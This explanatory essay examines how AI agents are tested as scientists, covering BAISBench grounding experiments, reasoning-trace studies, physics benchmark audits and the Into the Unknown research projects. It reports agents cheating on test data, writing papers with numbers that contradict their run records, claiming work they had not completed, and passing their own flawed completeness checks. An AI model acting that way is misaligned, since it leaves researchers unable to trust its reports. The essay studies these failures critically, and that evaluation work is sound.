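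Even so, the authors changed the test fairly. They graded each prediction as they had worded it, recorded the miss as a miss, and presented the stricter version as a new prediction. Before grading the 2025 prediction, they also specified that a person could choose the broad field and provide access to a laboratory, but couldn't supply the central idea. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply certain 4×4 matrices in 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. The authors admired this result but excluded it because people had chosen the problem and written the program that checked the answers.

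Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) publicized the prediction as "AI agents make a real scientific discovery", which leaves out the rules' requirement that agents do the whole job. Many readers would say that AlphaEvolve had already made a real discovery.

The 2026 edition graded the prediction as partly right. Edison Scientific, a team at Zhejiang University and Google's Co-Scientist had all reported discoveries, but there was no broad agreement that the discoveries were significant. So the grade depended on "meaningful", the least precise word in the prediction, and the people who had made the prediction decided whether that word applied. To their credit, they don't give themselves extra time. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* says that a forecast "that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast", and they count 33 of the 69 predictions they have graded since 2018 as hits.

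The new prediction is better in one respect, because comparing AI systems with human-led teams under equal conditions doesn't require agreement on what is meaningful. But the prediction covers only research on AI models, so even if it came true, it would be little evidence that AI systems can do research in battery chemistry.

Microsoft and OpenAI have a stronger reason to agree on who does the grading, because part of their contract depends on when OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines that as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under terms the companies agreed in October 2025, a panel of independent experts must now verify any claim by OpenAI to have succeeded, so OpenAI can no longer settle the matter with an announcement, according to Scientific American. The panel will have to decide how much work counts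 as "most".

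## Does a correct answer show scientific reasoning?

Two people can agree on a test's wording and graders and still disagree about what a pass means, because one cares only whether the answers are right and the other wants to know how the AI reached them. In 2026 several researchers ran experiments to address part of this disagreement. Some changed the data behind a question to see whether the answer changed too, and others read an agent's record of its work.

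### Taking the evidence away

The BAISBench benchmark gives an agent data files from published biology studies, which record how active each gene was in individual cells, and asks multiple-choice questions about what the studies found. Citing a BAISBench score as evidence of scientific ability assumes that the agent worked out its answers from the files. Zhang and Li (2026) tested that assumption in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* They call an answer evidence-grounded if it depends on the data supplied and would change if the data did.

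For each question, they made three kinds of edited file. In the first, they only shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which shouldn't affect the answer. In the second, they removed the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question. In the third, they reversed the evidence so that the data supported a different option. To check that each edit worked as intended, they chose in advance a statistic that would settle the question and recomputed it on every file. The same agent then worked on each version from scratch, with the same instructions and no web access.

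One question is about which gene served as a marker of endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. The original files support it because, of all the options, PECAM1 has the activity in endothelial cells that most exceeds its activity elsewhere. Zhang and Li removed this evidence in one version of the files by deleting PECAM1, and reversed it in another by swapping PECAM1's values in every cell with those of PAX7, one of the wrong options.

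All sixteen runs on this question, across five models, chose PECAM1 both with the original files and after the deletion. In the second case, only the three Claude Haiku 4.5 runs reported that the data couldn't settle the question. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left", and got full marks under the benchmark's rules. With the values swapped, eleven runs stayed with PECAM1 and five changed to PAX7, the answer the swapped data supported. The benchmark's rules give full marks to the eleven and nothing to the five.

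Zhang and Li's own measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), requires the right response to all of this. Write E for the original data, E₋ for the data with the evidence withdrawn and Eᵣ for the data with it reversed. Let a be the agent's answer, c the correct option and c′ the option that the reversed data support. Then

EGA = Pr[a(E) = c and (a(E₋) ≠ a(E) or flag(E₋)) and a(Eᵣ) = c′],

where flag means that the agent said the data didn't support an answer. In words, the agent must get the original question right, react when the evidence disappears, and follow the evidence when it points elsewhere. On the tendon question only the three Haiku runs qualify, so accuracy is 16 out of 16 and EGA is 3 out of 16.

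Zhang and Li also prove that no score computed from a single run can establish grounding. For any run, two agents could produce the same steps and answer on the original data even though only one of them would change its answer if somebody reversed the data. A marker who sees only that run has to give both agents the same mark. The proof applies to human candidates too. It rules out certainty, but a single run can still provide some evidence. An agent that computes the right statistic and quotes it is more likely to have used it than one that never opened the files.

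On 18 questions, the three Claude models averaged 95% with the data files and 83% without them, so the files added only 12 percentage points. The models' EGA averaged 41%.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
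| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA, partly because it sometimes changed its answer after a withdrawal without mentioning that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure, which requires the agent to mention that something is missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. With so few agents, the reversed ranking could be due to chance.

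Asking another AI to mark the working didn't solve the problem. When the AI marker had the official answer, it usually gave lower marks to runs that followed the reversed data than to runs that ignored them. It did much better once Zhang and Li told it that matching the official answer wasn't enough.

### When the data are wrong

The agents may still be reasoning from evidence, because the reversed data really were wrong. In another question, Zhang and Li had moved the activity of RHO, a gene active in the rod cells of the eye, to the cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 found RHO highest in the cones, correctly concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered rods. Read literally, the tendon question asks which gene researchers used as a marker, and editing a file can't change that.

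A calculation shows when it is reasonable to overrule the data. Suppose a biologist thinks the odds are 999 to 1 that PECAM1 rather than PAX7 marks endothelial cells, and that one file in a hundred has the two labels swapped. She opens a file that points to PAX7. She would see this 1% of the time if PECAM1 is the true marker and 99% of the time if PAX7 is. The odds become 999 × 0.01 to 1 × 0.99, or about 10 to 1 in favour of PECAM1, so she should keep her answer and report the anomaly. If she had started with no opinion, the same file would have made her 99% sure of PAX7. Working scientists have good reason to start with opinions. Big Think's *What do unexpected experimental results actually tell us?* points out that surprising results are more often bad science than discoveries.

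Zhang and Li repeated ten of the questions with a meaningless code in place of every gene name, so that the agents couldn't rely on what they already knew about the genes. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their accuracy with data fell only from 94% to 91%. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and EGA rose from 39% to 69%. So the agents had been able to analyse the data all along, but their prior knowledge had been overriding it, much as the biologist's calculation would suggest.

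In this experiment, it also seems possible to tell, at least roughly, whether the agents solved a problem by reasoning or from memory, because memory alone got them only 27%. It is commonly doubted that a test can show this. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*) that in general nobody can tell which of the two a system used.

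Prior knowledge doesn't justify everything the agents did, though. In most runs where they kept the original answer after a reversal, they never mentioned a conflict. They also had less reason to distrust reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, but they followed those only 67% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

The multiple-choice format is partly to blame. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and none of the runs with the original files, but in only 6% of the runs with reversed evidence. No option let an agent report that the data contradicted established biology, as a good scientist would.

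Zhang and Li also tried four problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, which uses synthetic genetic data, so an agent can recall little from memory. The Claude agents' answers changed with the data about as consistently as their answers agreed across repeated runs on unchanged data. But Claude Opus 5.5 got only 42% right on the original data and Haiku got none right, so the main difficulty was the analysis.

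These are small samples. BAISBench has 193 questions, but a single statistic could settle only 22, and Zhang and Li dropped four because the original data didn't support the official answer, leaving 18. Their 95% interval for how often Claude Opus 5.5 follows reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%. The experiment shows convincingly that a system can score high even when its answers are weakly grounded, but it gives only a rough estimate of how weak that grounding is.

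### Reading the working

Researchers can also read the record of what an agent did to find out how it reached its answer. In April 2026 a team including the materials scientists N. M. Anoop Krishnan and Kevin Jablonka reported on more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown compounds. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The team examined 619 of the records step by step. According to Science News, the agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of these records, made unsupported claims in 53%, and used contradictory evidence to revise their ideas in 26%.

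To get these figures, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step by type, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or judgement, and then draw links between the steps. The team counted evidence as ignored if no later step in the record used it. Three experts checked the labels and links in 25 records and agreed with the model about 96% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

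Some individual records show serious failures of reasoning. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of a candidate, an isopropyl ester, which showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real sample had three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

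The percentages are harder to interpret. A record counted towards the 68% if it contained even one unused observation, and the labelling instructions treated every observation as evidence, which could include the output of routine file operations. The 26% is a share of all the records, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and it had nothing to revise. The share of records in which an agent ran into a contradiction and left it unresolved is more informative. It was 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. Even these numbers need some caution, because the paper's appendix gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of revising a refuted belief as 41% in a table and 4% in the text.

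A record may also leave out a change of mind that did happen. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on stating revised beliefs. When the researchers made the agent follow a protocol that ties each change of belief to a particular piece of evidence, it went through the whole cycle from hypothesis to verdict. Krishnan and Jablonka's team had tried only two simple software arrangements around a model when they concluded that better software can't repair its reasoning. The protocol's results suggest that software can at least make an agent write its reasoning down.

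The team also argued that checking final answers can't detect these failures, but their results only partly support this. Agents did nearly as well as possible on tasks with a set procedure, but had less than a 10% chance of succeeding four times in a row on tasks where they had to form and reject hypotheses. Someone who checked only the answers would have noticed that something was wrong, but not what.

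All three models are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer agents have corrected themselves more readily. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study of 936 agents that did research and exchanged messages for 12 weeks. The agents routinely corrected their preliminary claims in public, and one retracted its headline result as soon as it found the mistake. But reviewers who had only the text of a paper often missed errors in the experimental code.

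### A right result with a wrong explanation

An agent can also analyse its data, get a result that holds up, and be wrong about why. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, asked agents to find a way to tell muons from electrons in a simulated light detector buried in ice. The agents could see when each photon reached the detector. One good method, already known, is to calculate the fraction of photons in each event that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. This fraction is higher for muons because light from one short stretch of their track reaches the detector at almost the same time.

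Five agents running Claude Opus 4.6 were free to choose their own approach, and none of them found a timing measure that worked at every distance. Three correctly recognised that early light mattered, but defined "early" as the first 20–25% of each event's own duration. At 10 metres this separated the particles well, with 92% of the photons in electron events counted as early, compared with 69% in muon events. The agents attributed the difference to electrons giving a sharper initial flash.

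The agents had the difference between electrons and muons backwards. When the same events are measured with a fixed window of one nanosecond, the share of light in that window is 17% for electrons and 37% for muons. Electron events contain about eight times as many photons, and a few late photons lengthen the event so much that most of its light falls in the first quarter of its duration. At 25 metres, where both kinds of event have only about four photons, the agents' measure couldn't separate them.

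Eulig found a result that looked right but had a wrong explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 with two Gemini models. (The abstract on the conference's website gives 4 of 8, but in the full paper Eulig classes one of the Gemini runs as an ordinary wrong result.) Eulig classified all the runs alone and claims only that the failure exists, not that it is common. Five of the Claude agents had received background notes with a false statement about which particle gives more early light. All five rejected it after looking at the data, which is the kind of belief revision that Krishnan and Jablonka's team found lacking. One of the five then defended a different measure with claims that its own tables contradicted.

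The proposed remedy is to turn the agent's explanation into a prediction about conditions it didn't use as support, and then test that prediction. This caught four of the seven cases. The other three were found only by comparison with the method already known to be good, which wouldn't be available in a real discovery. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so the checks still need to be tested on new runs.

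### Would scientists do better?

Zhang and Li, Eulig, and Krishnan and Jablonka's team tested machines but didn't give scientists the same tasks. Scientists ignore evidence too, so without that comparison it's hard to conclude that agents which ignore evidence aren't doing science. Chinn and Brewer distinguish seven ways scientists and science students respond to data that contradict their theory. In only one do they accept the data and change the theory. In the other six they discount the data somehow.

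The evidence on how often scientists do this is mixed. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn reviewed earlier work and report that laboratory studies generally seemed to show scientists seeking confirmation and ignoring contrary results, while historical case studies gave conflicting results. Researchers who analysed four meetings at a prominent immunology laboratory found that its members reasoned more about unexpected findings than about expected ones.

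People can also miss something obvious while they concentrate on a set task. For *A hypothesis is a liability*, researchers gave students made-up data on people's body mass index and daily steps. A plot of one against the other showed a gorilla. *The data-hypothesis conversation*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that students who only explored the data were almost five times more likely to notice it than students who also had three hypotheses to test. Critics objected in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that missing an irrelevant gorilla is hardly a scientific failure. Still, students who noticed it would have known that the data were fake.

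People's expectations can also affect how they analyse data, and AI agents have a similar weakness. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs and then the same question and data, in fields from political science to biology. The agents reported different and often opposite conclusions.

Many professors also ignore some evidence, so doing that can't by itself disqualify an AI. A fair comparison would give Zhang and Li's edited files to working biologists with the same questions and time limit. If most of them also answered PECAM1, we could learn little from the agents' 41% about whether agents reason as scientists do. The biologists might differ more from the agents in what they did next. A biologist who found the gene for a muscle stem cell marker active in all the blood vessels would probably email whoever had prepared the file.

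### When the reasoning matters

Jablonka told Science News that people can't typically trust a scientific result unless they trust the process behind it. That is too strong for results that somebody can check independently, such as a proof that passes a proof checker. Eulig accepts that checking outcomes is enough when people will use a system under the same conditions they tested it under.

A check needs to cover the claim that people will rely on. In the earlier example, an AI recommends a crystal because of its wide channels. Once a laboratory has confirmed that the crystal conducts well, the battery chemist can use it whatever the AI's reasons were. But if she picks her next ten compounds for their wide channels, she is relying on the AI's explanation, which one good measurement has hardly tested.

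Reasoning also matters when only a few of an agent's suggestions can be checked. A chemist whose laboratory can make five compounds a year has to choose among hundreds of suggestions before measuring any of them. If the agent has a long record of successful suggestions for similar compounds, she can rely on that record. For an unfamiliar kind of compound, she has to judge the agent's reasons.

Grounding matters most when the chemist wants an agent's analysis to count as new evidence. Suppose she asks it to reanalyse another group's raw data to check a published result. If the agent remembers the paper and repeats its conclusion, she will think she has two pieces of evidence when she has only one. The answer may well be correct, but it is worthless as a replication. If the published result is wrong, an agent that answers from memory will repeat the mistake and make it look better supported.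 A simple precaution is to replace the compounds' names with codes before handing over the data, since hiding gene names made Zhang and Li's agents much more likely to follow the evidence.

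## Can set tasks stand for a scientist's job?

An agent that reasons well from data still needs someone to supply the data and the question. In most tests of AI in science, the tester chooses a problem, decides what counts as a good answer and scores the agent. People then cite the score as a sign of how well the agent would do a scientist's job. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the tasks grew from questions that would take an expert an afternoon to whole research papers, but even the longest cover only part of the job.

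### Questions with a marking scheme

OpenAI released a benchmark called FrontierScience in December 2025 because older tests had become too easy. One of these, GPQA, consists of multiple-choice science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. Experts scored 70% on it, while GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with two tiers. Former olympiad medallists and coaches wrote 100 short-answer problems for the Olympiad tier. For the Research tier, doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote 60 problems that a scientist might meet partway through a project and need at least three to five hours to solve. Another AI model marks each Research answer out of ten against a rubric, and seven points count as a success. At launch, GPT-5.2 had the best scores, with 77% on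 the Olympiad tier and 25% on the Research tier. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the 25% is out of date.

The 25% score was hard to interpret even at the time. The question writers tried their drafts on OpenAI's models and discarded or rewrote the ones that the models answered well, which partly explains the low score. One published example asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms affects a nickel-containing dye, and what method makes the change possible. The rubric gives a point for describing one particular reaction and explaining how the size of a positive ion affects it, though the question mentions neither. A chemist who happened to know that reaction would easily get the point, but an equally good one who didn't might get nothing. Nobody measured how well scientists would do on the test, so nobody can say whether 25% was far below a typical professional's score or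 quite close to it.

FrontierScience's questions and answers are all in text. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) acknowledges that the test therefore leaves out work with images and laboratory equipment, and the invention of new hypotheses. In November 2026 OpenAI covered some of the missing laboratory work with BioBasicsBench, made with the enzyme-design firm Ligo. Its 100 tasks come from real experiments, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news article. They involve photographs of gels, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings, and a model has to spot errors or decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model in the test, averaged 66.7%, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

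Astra's mistakes were basic. In one task, it correctly saw that a gel showed two patterns of bands, but it mixed up which pattern belonged to which experiment and picked the wrong colony. A laboratory that trusted this answer might have spent days growing the wrong bacteria. In another task, it missed some colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies, so its count was about 12% too high.

AISLE, published two days after BioBasicsBench, has models direct automated laboratories. Seven models ran 4,079 real experiments in total. In one kind of task, a model had to find a mixture of up to eight ingredients that matched a target colour, usually within 12 attempts. None of the 54 runs on the eight-ingredient version met the strict target. GPT-5.5 scored about 91 on these optimisation tasks in simulation but 16 with real equipment.

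The AISLE team also made the equipment measure out liquids slightly wrongly partway through some runs, without telling the models. This made a real difference in 20 runs, and the models got back to the target in 12 of them. Claude repeated an old recipe, saw that the result had changed and correctly concluded that something in the system was different. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi, a Chinese model, noticed a similar inconsistency, attributed it to noise and never recovered. Working out that an instrument has drifted is a large part of laboratory work that a written question can hardly test, even though mixing colours is not important science.

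### When the test is wrong

A model can also score badly because the questions or the marking are faulty. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, were puzzled that models scored poorly on physics benchmarks when physicists who used the models found them very capable. The Yale-led team checked six benchmarks. For four of them, they ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions and gave physics PhD students the 250 that the benchmarks' own marking had counted as wrong. The students found that 143 of these questions were faulty or had a wrong official answer. In another 95, the model was right but the marking software had rejected its answer, and in the remaining 12 the model was wrong.

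The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reported the 12 in 250 as the headline result. The count is 19 in 308 when the other two benchmarks are included.

Some of the faults are in the marking or in the questions themselves. In a problem about a rope tied round three balls, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The official answer was √6P/18, which is the same number, but the marking software gave the model zero. Another question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector, without giving a distance or a speed. The model replied that there wasn't enough information to tell, but the official answer was 33 nanoseconds.

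After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose a great deal. The table shows the three benchmarks that experts wrote from scratch, where the model is less likely to have seen the answers:

| Benchmark | Original score | Questions | Corrected score | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 47% | 202 | 79% | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of solids and liquids) | 61% | 50 | 87% | 49 |
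| CritPt (research-level physics) | 32% | 70 | 88% | 54 |

The rows use different sets of questions, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure how much the model improved. In the run that the students audited, GPT-5.6 Sol was marked right within five attempts on 104 of the 202 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, or 51%. The students looked only at the other 98, and Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of those as faulty. That alone raises the score to 90%, or 104 of the remaining 116. Faulty questions shouldn't count against the model, but there may also be some among the 104, where it got credit for agreeing with a wrong answer.

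For CritPt, the marking also changed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis got the original 32% by averaging five attempts. The corrected score is an average over four attempts, which a different AI judge marked against the auditors' own answers because the official ones are secret. Under the new marking, the model already scored 83% before anyone reworded a question. The News International reported a rise from 32% to 94.4% but warned that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 94.4% is the share of problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts, so part of that rise comes from switching from an average to a best result.

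The audit is open to criticism because the students saw an AI-written review of each case before they decided, and two students judging the same case disagreed 29% of the time. But most of those disagreements were about whether the question or the marking software was at fault. Only 22 were about whether the model was at fault, and even if all of them were added to the 12, the model's errors would still be a small minority. Anthropic's experts separately corrected 31 CritPt problems, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88% on their version. So the low scores had seriously understated what these models can do with a well-posed question.

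Correcting the questions also made them less like research. In one CritPt problem about a magnetic material, the expert added a formula to show which of two common conventions applied, because the choice changes the energy by a factor of four. A physicist doing her own research has to notice and fill such gaps. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none. John Sous, one of the Yale physicists, told The News International that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He thinks interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it.

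### Beating the published result

A task can be closer to research if the goal is to improve a score rather than match a stored answer. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) chose 20 scientific benchmarks for which researchers had already published their best machine-learning models. The tasks included finding dead trees in images and predicting the conductivity of polymers. Four agents each got 12 hours and eight powerful graphics processors to beat the published model, and on every benchmark at least one agent succeeded.

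Most of the gains came from routine engineering, such as adjusting how fast a model learns or making it bigger. In one of the most successful runs, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced one standard image detector with another and nearly doubled the score for finding cones on Mars. Many scientists are paid to do this kind of work. But the researchers who built the published models may not have spent 12 hours trying to improve the score, so beating their models doesn't show that an AI system can beat a scientist who is trying equally hard.

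In a pilot study that used the researchers' original files, agents cheated or cut corners on 5 of 12 tasks, for instance by reporting only the results for a favourable part of the test data. After Zhong and colleagues kept the test data away from the agents and had a separate agent do the scoring, their auditors found no further cheating. They also gave the agents simple written aids for developing ideas and keeping track of experiments. Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, so its earlier result had partly reflected its setup.

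### Fifteen projects that nobody had done

The test closest to a real project appeared in October 2026. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, who proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, and each would deserve publication if done well. The projects are in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and an agent needs only a computer to attempt them.

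One of the projects would suit the battery chemist. An existing model calculates the forces between atoms from a hand-designed description of each atom's surroundings. The scientist wanted to replace this with a description learned from data, and to know whether the new model would be as accurate, need less data and work for other metals. About half of the projects are more exploratory. In one, an agent has to find out how much noise a quantum computer can have before a certain calculation fails, and must first decide which experiments would show that.

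Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a document stating everything its own paper had to achieve. It could use the web and had no time limit. If it stopped early, the researchers restarted it, for up to five rounds. Nine agents wrote a paper on each project, for a total of 135 papers, which took an average of about 14 hours each.

A paper had to meet three conditions:

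- **Integrity:** it makes no false or unverifiable claims. Every number, for instance, has to match a record of the run that produced it.
- **Completeness:** the agent has handed in everything the task required, including its code and records.
- **Sufficiency:** the work achieves what the scientist said a successful follow-up must achieve.

For each project, Claude Opus 5 turned the scientist's requirements into detailed rubrics, which the scientist then corrected. Under strict marking, a paper meets a condition only if every rubric item for that condition gets the highest possible rating. The more lenient marking requires this of at least 90% of the items. The main result uses strict marking and requires a paper to meet all three conditions.

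None of the 135 papers managed that, and 114 failed on integrity. The table gives the share of each agent's 15 papers that met each condition:

| Agent | Integrity: strict | Integrity: 90% | Completeness: strict | Completeness: 90% | Sufficiency: strict | Sufficiency: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 87% | 7% | 53% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 60% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 20% |
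| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27% | 60% | 0% | 27% | 0% | 20% |
| Best of the other six | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 13% |

A paper can pass most items and still fail strict marking. GPT-6 Astra passed about 84% of the items on completeness and sufficiency. If a project had 30 such items and a paper had an independent 84% chance of passing each, only about one paper in 190 would pass them all. Many items are also closer to record-keeping than to science. The judge faulted 128 papers for missing or inadequate files, such as a dated plan written before the final tests. It faulted 83 for missing the scientist's targets and did not fault the other 52 on that point.

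Some of the targets may be impossible. In the project on atomic forces, the best outcome includes matching the old model's accuracy with at most half the data. Nobody has done the project, so nobody knows whether any method can do this. An excellent scientist might fail the test after trying everything sensible and honestly reporting that it didn't work.

These points make the zero less damning, but the agents still did poorly. Their instructions stated every requirement in advance, and most of the papers fell short even with 90% marking.

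### Careless or dishonest?

Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers that failed the integrity check "not honest". Of these, 90 didn't match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't completed.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had people trace 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run than the one the paper named. The rubric items designed to catch outright cheating almost never found any. A misplaced number would still mislead the battery chemist if she relied on it, but it needs a different remedy from an invented one. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept at least 87% of the misplaced ones.

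Lee and colleagues read the work records behind 64 papers and found that agents had judged their own work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then based its completeness check on that program's list instead of the plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs finished, and the agent accepted this result.

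Lee and colleagues also count giving up on a goal too soon as a weakness in an agent. After many attempts to improve a method, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the method had missed its target and did worse than the old one on all three additional materials, then wrote the paper. A good scientist might well have tried another approach first, but it was right to report the failure, and many human authors would have been less frank about it.

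### The judge, and the missing human scores

GPT-6 Astra, the agent with the best results, was also the judge that did all the marking. It marked each paper four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the four verdicts were passes. In a separate check on 52 papers, it gave the same overall grade all four times in 87% of cases.

Lee and colleagues tested whether scientists agreed with the judge by showing each scientist three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own paper. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had met its goal. The scientists also named 133 major weaknesses, as they would in a journal review. The rubrics covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 83% of the ones covered. Agreement was lowest on scientific quality and impact, where the rubrics covered 75% of the comments and the judge agreed with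 64% of those. One scientist complained that a paper listed earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method, but the judge had rated the same discussion as substantive.

Most of this evidence starts from scientists' criticisms, so it shows that the judge can find faults in weak papers but not that it would recognise a good one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company mark 30 of the papers with the same rubrics. It passed twice as many on integrity as the original judge did, but it ranked the groups of agents from different companies in the same order. The ranking therefore looks more dependable than the figure of 114.

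Lee and colleagues don't report marking any human-written paper with these rubrics, so the figure of 114 is hard to interpret. Human papers contain plenty of mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention statcheck, a program that recalculates the statistics in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of those it examined. If the 15 original papers came with full records of every run, some might fail the integrity check too. Wan and Zhu offer a partial check on their own benchmark, which simulates real laboratories. When they replay an expert's recorded route through each task, it averages 97.8 out of 100, so a high score is possible. This check can't be done for projects that no expert has carried out.

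### Peer review as a test

Journals and conferences judge papers without such rubrics, so a natural test is to send them papers written by AI. Sakana sent the ICLR workshop three papers by its second system, and the workshop accepted one. In March 2026 *Nature* published Sakana's account of the system, called the AI Scientist, which proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper. People wrote that article, so its acceptance doesn't mean that the journal's referees approved a paper by an AI.

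The workshop's decision supports the claim that an AI has written at least one paper that human referees thought good enough for a workshop. Sakana's system also chose its own question, so in that respect it did more of a scientist's job than the agents in *Into the Unknown*. But one acceptance from three submissions is little evidence about the system's reliability, and peer review is a weaker check on an AI than on a person. Referees usually read the paper and trust that the experiments happened as described, and an AI that invents results doesn't risk its career as a human author would.

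Beel and colleagues evaluated the earlier version of the AI Scientist in 2025. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Beel's team found papers with made-up numbers and experiments that didn't support the conclusions. The accepted paper came from a newer system, so it may not have had the same faults. But a referee would still want the records as well as the text, because an invented number looks the same as a measured one on the page.

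In a more demanding kind of review, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research problems behind two unpublished conference papers and asked the human authors to judge the results. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents did the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are very few, and authors may be hard on a rival version of their own work. But they had already worked on the problems, so a paper's polish was less likely to impress them.

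### What the tasks leave out

Somebody still has to choose the problem when a task is longer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* describes a benchmark that scores models on whole projects as well as on single questions, but experts chose the projects.

Leaving out the choice of project matters most in *Into the Unknown*, because the test is otherwise so close to real research. Ten scientists drew on years of experience to pick 15 directions worth pursuing. An agent that met every condition on most of them would have shown that it can carry out a computational project somebody else planned, which is what many doctoral students do for their first year or two. That would be strong evidence about a large part of the job, but it would not show that the agent can find a project worth pursuing.

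An agent can also lose credit on a set task for a decision that would be sensible at work. Lee and colleagues count it against an agent if it narrows the project without permission, even though the agents had nobody to ask. They accept that such changes can be reasonable in research. If the battery chemist realised after a month that half of her planned calculations were pointless, she would drop them and tell her collaborators why.

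Most of these tests leave out physical experiments, and it may be easier to change the laboratory than to build an AI that can work in an ordinary one. Logan Wright, a physicist at Yale, wants experiments in which a machine controls every input and output, so that an AI can run them through code. The News International describes one in which Claude adjusts laser pulses aimed at rubidium atoms and collects the data, doing a week of human work in a night. If more laboratories were built this way, an AI could do a larger share of the work without becoming more capable, because people would have removed some of the tasks it can't do now.

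Finally, no agent had to deal with errors found later in its work. A scientist whose paper contains a number from the wrong run may hear about it a year later from a group that can't reproduce her work. She then has to find the mistake, correct the paper and decide which of her later results still stand. The test in *Into the Unknown* ended within hours, when the agents finished their papers.

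## Tests that ask an AI to repeat a historical discovery

Some of the targets in those 15 follow-up projects may have been impossible to reach. In a rediscovery test, an AI gets only what people knew before a historical discovery and tries to make that discovery. The task is known to be possible because somebody has already done it, and nobody has to argue about whether the answer is right or whether it matters. The standard is also hard to change afterwards, since it is what Einstein or Darwin did.

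### The Einstein Test

In May 2026 a team including the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone proposed a detailed version called the Einstein Test. It works like this:

1. The developers give a testing team the AI's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts picks a discovery and collects everything that people knew before it, leaving out anything later. The AI may train on this collection and consult it during the test, but it must not have learned from anything else.
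3. The testers explain the problem that scientists faced at the time. They try not to draw attention to facts that only hindsight shows were crucial.
4. Experts act as the AI's research assistants. If it asks for data that scientists of the period could have gathered, they supply it. If the experiment was impossible then, they say so, and the AI may design another, which the experts have to get done.
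5. The AI works until it announces an answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

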